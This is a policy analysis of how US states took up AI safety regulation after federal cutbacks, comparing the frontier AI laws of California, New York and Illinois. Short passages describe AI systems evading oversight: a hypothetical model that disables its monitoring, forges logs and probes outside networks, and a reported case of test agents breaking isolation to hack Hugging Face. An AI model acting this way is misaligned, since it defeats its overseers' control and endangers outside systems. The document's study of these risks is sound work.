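# State governments as refuges for AI safety policy capacity during federal retrenchment

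## Federal cutbacks and what policy capacity consists of

In 2023 and 2024, the US federal government did much of the public work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on the subject, and the Department of Commerce opened an institute to test new models. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. His administration later renamed the institute and redirected its work. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and had assigned state offices to administer those laws.

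States would be a refuge for AI safety policy capacity if capacity lost at the federal level survived there, or grew again, until Washington could use it. State activity began only partly as a response to federal retrenchment, the cutting back or redirection of federal AI safety work since January 2025. California's legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, while the federal AI Safety Institute was still hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but defended the state's right to act where Congress had not. Within weeks of Trump's return, *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, described the states as "regulators of first resort" on new technologies.

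### The five parts of policy capacity

Policy capacity is a government's ability to make and carry out policy in a field. It has five parts.

- Legal authority is the power to require something of a company and to penalize it for refusing. An office without this power depends on the company's consent.
- Skilled staff are the people who can design a test of, say, whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and who can judge a company's own account of such a test.
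- Information covers incident reports, test results and access to models before their release. Developers keep much of what they know about their newest models secret for competitive reasons, so a government has to obtain it by law or by agreement.
- Money pays for everything else. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reckons on about $350,000 a year, with overheads, for each technical employee of a federal testing center.
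- Technical means are the computers, secure facilities and test software. IFP expects a finished set of tests to run for many years before it needs a major update, so this part can outlast the people who built it.

A government can have some of these and lack others. The federal government did, even before 2025.

### What Washington had built by the end of 2024

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", in October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. The order's main requirement for developers relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, their protections against theft of the finished model, and the results of their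 safety tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the high training thresholds in later state bills to this order. State law therefore still uses the order's method of deciding which models to cover, though the order is no longer in effect.

The Department of Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. In February 2024 it named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* added five more leaders that April. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of capabilities relevant to national security. He had led the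 language model alignment team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation project grew into the testing organization METR. Adam Russell came from the University of Southern California, Rob Reich came on leave from Stanford, and Mara Quintero Campbell and Mark Latonero came from other federal offices. Much of the team was therefore drawn from universities and other parts of the government, and people recruited this way often have jobs to return to.

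Money was short from the beginning. Senate Democrats announced up to $10 million in the fiscal year 2024 spending bill to establish the institute. For the following year, Biden asked Congress for $65 million to let Commerce carry out central parts of the order, according to *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, an issue brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Axios, reporting the April appointments, described NIST as short of cash and warned that staff alone would not meet the administration's goals.

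The institute also had no power over the companies whose models it tested. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke recalls that leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute. Congress had not written the institute's duties into a statute, so a new president could change its name, leaders and purpose without anyone's approval.

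### What the retrenchment removed

The first and clearest loss was the requirement that companies report large training runs, which lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The federal government could no longer use it to obtain information that companies had no other duty to share. The revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, as Fortune (2025) pointed out a month later, though the magazine also called the institute "effectively done for".

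That judgment rested on layoffs that had not yet happened. On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its CHIPS Act semiconductor subsidy programs. Axios described the institute as gutted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, gave a similar figure but added that officials had not settled the scope. The plan covered probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weak job protection, and an institute barely a year old probably had many of them.

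In March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about one-seventh of the number it had prepared to cut. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices, and none were technical staff.

A second round of layoffs came that October, during a government shutdown. The White House budget office counted about 600 across Commerce, while a department official put the figure nearer 440. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) found fewer than 40 at NIST, in a program for small manufacturers and another on business performance, neither of which tests AI models. The cuts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, were closer to AI policy. The bureau lost people who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' compliance questions.

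So these counts do not show the mass dismissal of federal AI testers that much of the early coverage treated as done. Resignations are harder to trace. ABC News mentions departures from the center but gives no number, and Axios observed in March 2025 that scientists and engineers who leave government can easily find private work. But Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, and *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, cited two people familiar with the center who said that testing and research continued. Transformer counted the center's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. There is therefore little evidence of a dismissed federal testing corps that state governments could have hired.

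The damage to the institute's leadership is much better documented. Kelly left in February 2025, the same month the administration kept the institute's staff out of the AI summit in Paris. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November the center still had no permanent leader.

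The institute's purpose also changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its mandate toward national security risks and foreign AI. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing on it predates the change and uses CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mission is to serve as industry's main point of contact, run voluntary evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The page's examples of risks do not include loss of human control over an AI system, which most of the state bills in the CSIS comparison cover.

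The loss of published model assessments affects the states more directly. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from releasing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter that month to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, about reports of such an order. ABC News overstated the restriction when it later reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. In late 2026 NIST was inviting comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring how much help an AI system gives its users, and the center's page still showed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. The restriction seems to cover results for particular models, while the center still publishes guidance on methods. A state office can use such guidance to design or judge a test, but not to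 learn how a new American model performed.

Federal funding for CAISI has held roughly steady. Congress allotted the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, about what it had offered at the founding. IFP puts the working budget at roughly $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. But IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and that the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would take $84 million. According to Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

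### Federal interest partly returns

The administration's attitude began to shift in 2026. In January Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 raised the figure to $27 million. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered having the government review such models before release, but the June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme. CAISI also signed testing agreements with more developers.

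Washington still had strong legal powers, but they lay outside CAISI. On June 12 the federal government used export controls to cut off non-citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, and CAISI's findings had little influence on it. The officials with authority over the model had no obligation to listen to the CAISI staff who understood it.

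In late June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the center, but it would not by itself require any company to submit a model for testing.

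In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, after what a White House official called coordination problems with Commerce. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political pressure will soften the center's findings. Others think that being close to the president could bring it prominence and money. Both could turn out to be right. A better-funded center that reports privately to the White House would add to federal capacity without giving state officials any more information.

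### How state and federal power fit together

States can regulate business without federal permission under their general power to protect their residents, and that power extends to out-of-state companies that do business with those residents. The closest example is privacy, where California enacted a consumer law in 2018. By early 2025 Kohler counted at least nineteen states with comprehensive privacy statutes, which technology companies have to follow when they handle data from residents of those states. The Constitution sets some limits. For example, states can't favor local firms over competitors from other states.

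The larger limit is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 does by forbidding states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. Federal law can also preempt state law when a company cannot obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), patients argued that state law required makers of a generic drug to give stronger warnings, but federal rules required the generic label to match the brand-name label. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the state requirement because the companies could not comply with both on their own.

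A federal standard can also leave room for the states. States may set a minimum wage higher than the federal one, and many do. But Congress has forbidden states to require nutrition labels on packaged food that differ from the federal label.

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither a minimum standard for frontier AI that states could exceed (a floor) nor a limit on how strict state rules could be (a ceiling). A December 2025 executive order had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would preempt them. A floor would leave state offices with their own rules to enforce, while a ceiling could abruptly end their legal authority. Even then, their staff, test software and incident reports would remain for as long as a legislature saw a reason to fund them.

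## The three state laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. California's came first and grew out of the failure of a much stricter bill.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. According to CSIS, it would have placed duties on developers, auditors and the operators of computing clusters. A company renting out computers for training would have had to check who its customers were. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers would have needed safety procedures before training began, a yearly audit, a way to report incidents within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely.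 Penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing.

The shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts what a better law would contain. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group.

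The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models circulated a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and published the final version on June 17. Reviewers of the draft included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report favored transparency, testing by outside experts and protection for whistleblowers. California got its advice largely from universities and research institutes, and Newsom had called on them before the federal retrenchment began.

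Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he amended it to require more disclosure from frontier developers and to strengthen its protections for their employees. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the amended bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor". Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

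Lawmakers narrowed the bill further before passing it. The July version required large developers to hire outside evaluators, but the final text only requires them to disclose to what extent they used any. Lawmakers also dropped a clause under which the attorney general would have reported to them if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. That clause partly addressed Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Without it, the law he signed applies only to models above the same 10^26 threshold. Lawmakers made the bill stricter in one respect, by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

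*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The state senate approved the final version of the bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, by 29 votes to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. The next day, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) suggested that other states might use the law as a template if the federal government did not preempt it first.

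### New York and Illinois adopt the template

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill was stricter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Early versions also required companies to hire outside auditors and protected whistleblowers.

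Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders on changes that the legislature would pass in the new year, a common practice in New York. In March 2026, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the whole article that the 2025 bill had created and replaced it with one that mostly uses California's wording. The new article drops the ban on risky releases, the audits and the whistleblower rules. It keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and creates an office with power to write further rules.

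Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker used the signing to cite federal inaction as part of the case for a state law, complaining that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template". Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit, and the act also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

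CSIS compared six state bills, including one pending in Michigan and another in Massachusetts, with three frameworks from outside state law. It found that the strictest versions failed and the more moderate ones, which resembled what companies were already doing, became law. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect" in which bills elsewhere moved quickly toward California's version once the state had settled on one that industry could accept. Many of the same companies, advocacy groups and academics also took part in each debate.

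The pattern is real but rests on few cases. Because New York and Illinois borrowed from California, their laws are not independent evidence of what a legislature will accept. California's legislature did pass SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it. Illinois enacted the audit duty that California and New York had both dropped, and no one in the Illinois House voted against the bill.

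### What the laws require

**Coverage.** Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26 that define a frontier model. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The laws classify a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties and the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could therefore train a model as capable as any on the market and face no fine under these laws for failing to report a serious incident.

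Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
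- escaped the control of its developer or user

Stock market losses do not count toward the billion dollars. A risk also does not count if it comes from information that is already public elsewhere in much the same form.

**The safety framework.** A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws list ten topics, including security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model will get around the company's own oversight. The core of the document is a set of thresholds. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. The company would then explain how it tests for this ability and which safeguards it applies if a model has it.

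The company chooses the threshold, the test and the safeguard. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The wording differs slightly between states. California's statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles it, which might give the state a better case against a vague framework.

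Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. Companies can include all this in the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

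This duty applies at a later stage than the one in Biden's revoked order. None of the state laws requires companies to give notice of a large training run, and a company doesn't have to file a release report for a model it only uses internally.

**Summaries of risk from internal use.** The laws partly cover that gap by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They could be a state's only official source on a powerful model in the months before its release. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies will file summaries even when nothing has changed, and that the filings will become a formality unless state staff analyze them.

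All three laws require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The fourth is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not oblige the company to tell any of the three states.

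California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed, sets 72 hours. All three laws require companies to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also let developers satisfy some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

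**Whistleblower protection.** California and Illinois forbid developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 1047 would also have covered contractors and subcontractors. New York's rewritten act has no section on whistleblowers.

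Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable.

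| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Safety framework | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Report before release | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
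| Incident reports | From January 1, 2026, within 15 days | From January 1, 2027, within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027, within 72 hours |
| Danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | From January 1, 2026 | None | From January 1, 2027 |
| Statement of ownership and contacts, with a fee | None | From January 1, 2027, renewed every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed every year |
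| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State's first yearly report on incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later. As a result, during 2027 large developers will have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. They can probably use the framework they wrote for California.

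### An incident in March 2027

Suppose a large developer's engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use an unreleased model as a programming assistant. (New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.) On Tuesday, March 2, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs of the software that monitors the model. By 3 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday, March 4, the company knows that the model switched off the monitoring, wrote false log entries to hide this, and probed outside computer networks for weaknesses while the monitoring was off. The model was not being tested at the time, and nobody is hurt. The company judges that the episode shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, which makes the episode a critical safety incident.

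In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. If that happened on Thursday afternoon, both reports are due by 3 p.m. Eastern on Sunday, March 7, because neither law's text makes an exception for weekends. The New York report goes to DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

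California gives the company 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the count starts on Thursday, the deadline is Friday, March 19. A stricter reading, which counts from the gaps in the logs, would make it March 17. Under either deadline, California could be the last of the three states to receive a report, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. But the company might well file in all three on Sunday, since they require much the same information: the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description.

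If the team instead found at 9 a.m. on Friday, March 5, that the model had broken into the control system of a water treatment plant and altered the chemical dosing, people might be about to drink poisoned water. Under all three laws, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Saturday to tell an authority that can act, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction over the plant. This authority need not be the office that administers the AI law. The ordinary reports to the states would probably still be due, so Cal OES could receive its own report two weeks after the local police are told.

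California and Illinois may pass a company's incident report to the federal government, and New York may share it with other government bodies. All three states exempt the report from their public records laws. Unless the company or someone else discloses the incident, the public might first learn of it from a yearly state report with the names removed, in January 2028 at the earliest.

### How much the laws add to company practice

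Critics object that the laws mostly codify what the large companies were already doing. New York's legislature came close to agreeing when it included in its act a finding that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Twenty companies had agreed to similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In 2025, while the main state bills were under discussion, Anthropic published a model transparency framework and offered it to legislators. A company that already published a framework and detailed system cards had little new to write when SB 53 took effect.

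Companies also influenced what the laws left out. CSIS reports that legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. It attributes the loss of bans on risky releases to industry opposition and worries about burdensome rules. The law firm Mintz (2025) observed that the leading AI labs did not publicly oppose SB 53 and that some supported it. Their acceptance does not prove that the law lacks substance, because a large company may welcome a rule that binds its less careful competitors. But legislators tended to drop the provisions that would have let outsiders check a company's work or stopped a release.

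Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve, so a company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company can also drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new framework. Because the law doesn't require outside verification, the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It considered New York's RAISE Act a better model because that bill still required reasonable safety protocols. Four months later, New York replaced the bill's approach with California's.

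Defenders reply that the laws make companies' safety promises enforceable. Before 2026 a company could ignore its own framework and risk little more than bad publicity. In California the attorney general can now sue it for doing so, or for misleading the public about the risks of its models. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from a think tank that usually favors light regulation suggests that the laws' narrow scope has won them allies that SB 1047 would have struggled to find.

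There is also evidence that companies' voluntary practice was poor. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, which also rates developers, gave the best company 34 percent for risk management maturity. These figures partly support the defenders, since they show that a law had much to improve, but a duty to follow one's own framework improves little if the framework is weak. The 30-day rule does at least require a company that lowers its standards to do so publicly and give a reason.

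The duties to report incidents and to summarize internal risks are harder to dismiss as existing practice, because they give state officials a legal right to information that companies could previously keep to themselves. How much the states gain will depend on how they use that information. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which Cuéllar co-wrote, predicts that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

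None of the three laws lets a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily, and CSIS points out that another company might have chosen differently. The federal government can at least use export controls. New York would have had its own power under the ban on risky releases that its legislature passed in June 2025 and repealed the following March.

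## The state offices that carry out the laws

Because none of the three states can block a model's release, their offices work mainly with documents that companies send them. Officials have to judge whether a filing is complete, whether it describes a real danger and who else should see it. New York set up an office for this work, while California and Illinois gave much of it to agencies that otherwise handle disasters such as fires and floods.

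### California

Cal OES coordinates California's emergency response and is replacing the state's 911 system. The governor proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency in fiscal 2026–27, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which may explain why legislators chose it to receive reports about AI.

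The center hosts Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which links to a confidential portal where frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents and large developers can submit their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets a large developer replace the usual three-month schedule for these summaries with another reasonable one by notifying Cal OES in writing. In New York, the state office has to agree to the change.

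Cal OES can share incident reports with the governor and legislators but not with people who file public records requests, according to the news site CalMatters. Legislators may receive the reports with trade secrets redacted. The agency's yearly anonymized report, which starts in 2027, must also omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Californians may therefore learn how many incidents the agency reviewed but not which models caused them.

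Cal OES does not post a running count of filings on its page, so the 2027 report should give the first official count of incidents. SB 53 does not require a count of the risk summaries.

The law gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, demand more evidence after a report or impose a fine. It can make rules only about the federal standards that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes in its summary. Employees of AI companies can also take their concerns to the attorney general, who must produce an anonymized report on those concerns each year from 2027.

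The governor requested two positions and $618,000 a year for all of Cal OES's work under SB 53. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations. According to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the administration said that late amendments to SB 53 had kept Cal OES's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. Legislators therefore voted on the final bill without an estimate of what Cal OES, the main recipient of information under the bill, would need. The request covered a fiscal year that began in July 2026, six months after companies' duties took effect.

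The request for the attorney general's Department of Justice was larger, at eight posts and $2.2 million in the first year. The two requests together come to about $2.8 million, less than a fifth of CAISI's working budget.

Two people can probably handle the volume of summaries. If six large developers each filed one every quarter, Cal OES would receive 24 a year, or two a month. Telling a thorough assessment from a thin one is harder. Someone reading a company's claim that its model gives no real help to a bioweapons builder needs to know which tests the company should have run and how it might have made the model look weaker than it is. An emergency agency has had little reason to employ people with this expertise.

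By January 1, 2027, and each year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The California State Assembly, in its analysis of the bill, describes this as a way to keep the law current as technology changes. For example, better training methods might produce a dangerous model with fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10^26. The department could point this out, but only legislators could change the threshold. The department, too, asked for money to carry out SB 53, according to a California State Assembly budget agenda.

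#### The Hugging Face hack

An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of what California had asked companies to report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with their usual safeguards turned off. Most ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

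The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That position fits the law's narrow definition of a reportable loss of control, which requires death or injury, and a break-in at a software company will rarely cause either. OpenAI published its own account of the episode and may also have described it in a confidential summary to Cal OES. But the state had no clear right to an incident report on one of the most serious containment failures that year.

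California's government responded quickly. In September the governor ordered new safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November the state's Government Operations Agency, after consulting Cal OES and outside experts, recommended much stronger powers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

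These are still recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. If adopted, they would change the kind of staff California needs. An official who can order a shutdown would have to decide within hours whether a company's account of an emergency is right, and a wrong decision could cut off millions of users. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues treats how officials sort incident reports by urgency, even under the existing law, as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years.

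### New York

New York's DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) office is part of a department that otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who will be deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

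Registration is the clearest difference from California. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires three contacts who can answer the state's questions. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it and anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 percent or more.

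This resembles a license, except that approval does not depend on whether a model is safe. A company that files honestly and pays can operate. If it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, without going through the attorney general. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company in this class. A company that wants to keep its owners secret could easily afford that, but it would be operating illegally and risking larger penalties.

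Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that register. The list will help the office as much as the public, because if a listed company sends no risk summary for six months, DIGIT can ask why. California has no register, so Cal OES must work out for itself which companies must report to it. That is easy for OpenAI or Anthropic, but harder for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue or one whose further training has taken an older model over the training threshold.

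The second big difference is the power to make rules. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), points to this authority and calls some of the act's provisions a marked departure from California's law. DIGIT may consider requiring companies to send it their safety frameworks directly or to provide more information after an incident, including facts that a "short and plain" incident report leaves out. A rule that let it halt a release would probably exceed this power, because the act authorizes rules to carry out its existing provisions and to improve safety and transparency. Hochul said in September that the state could also look into safeguards such as a kill switch, but she might need new legislation to mandate one.

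#### Who may read New York's reports

DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to restrict reports on internal use to authorized staff. It must review every incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies after weighing factors such as an incident's severity and the need for coordination. It must also consider sending them to the attorney general.

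The act exempts both kinds of document from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption for risk summaries refers to section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone who wanted the summaries could try to use that drafting error in court, although the legislature's intention seems clear enough.

DIGIT sends its yearly report on incidents to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the heads of two committees. The report must also include any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. This gives the office a regular way to tell legislators that a definition is too narrow, as California's seemed to be in July 2026.

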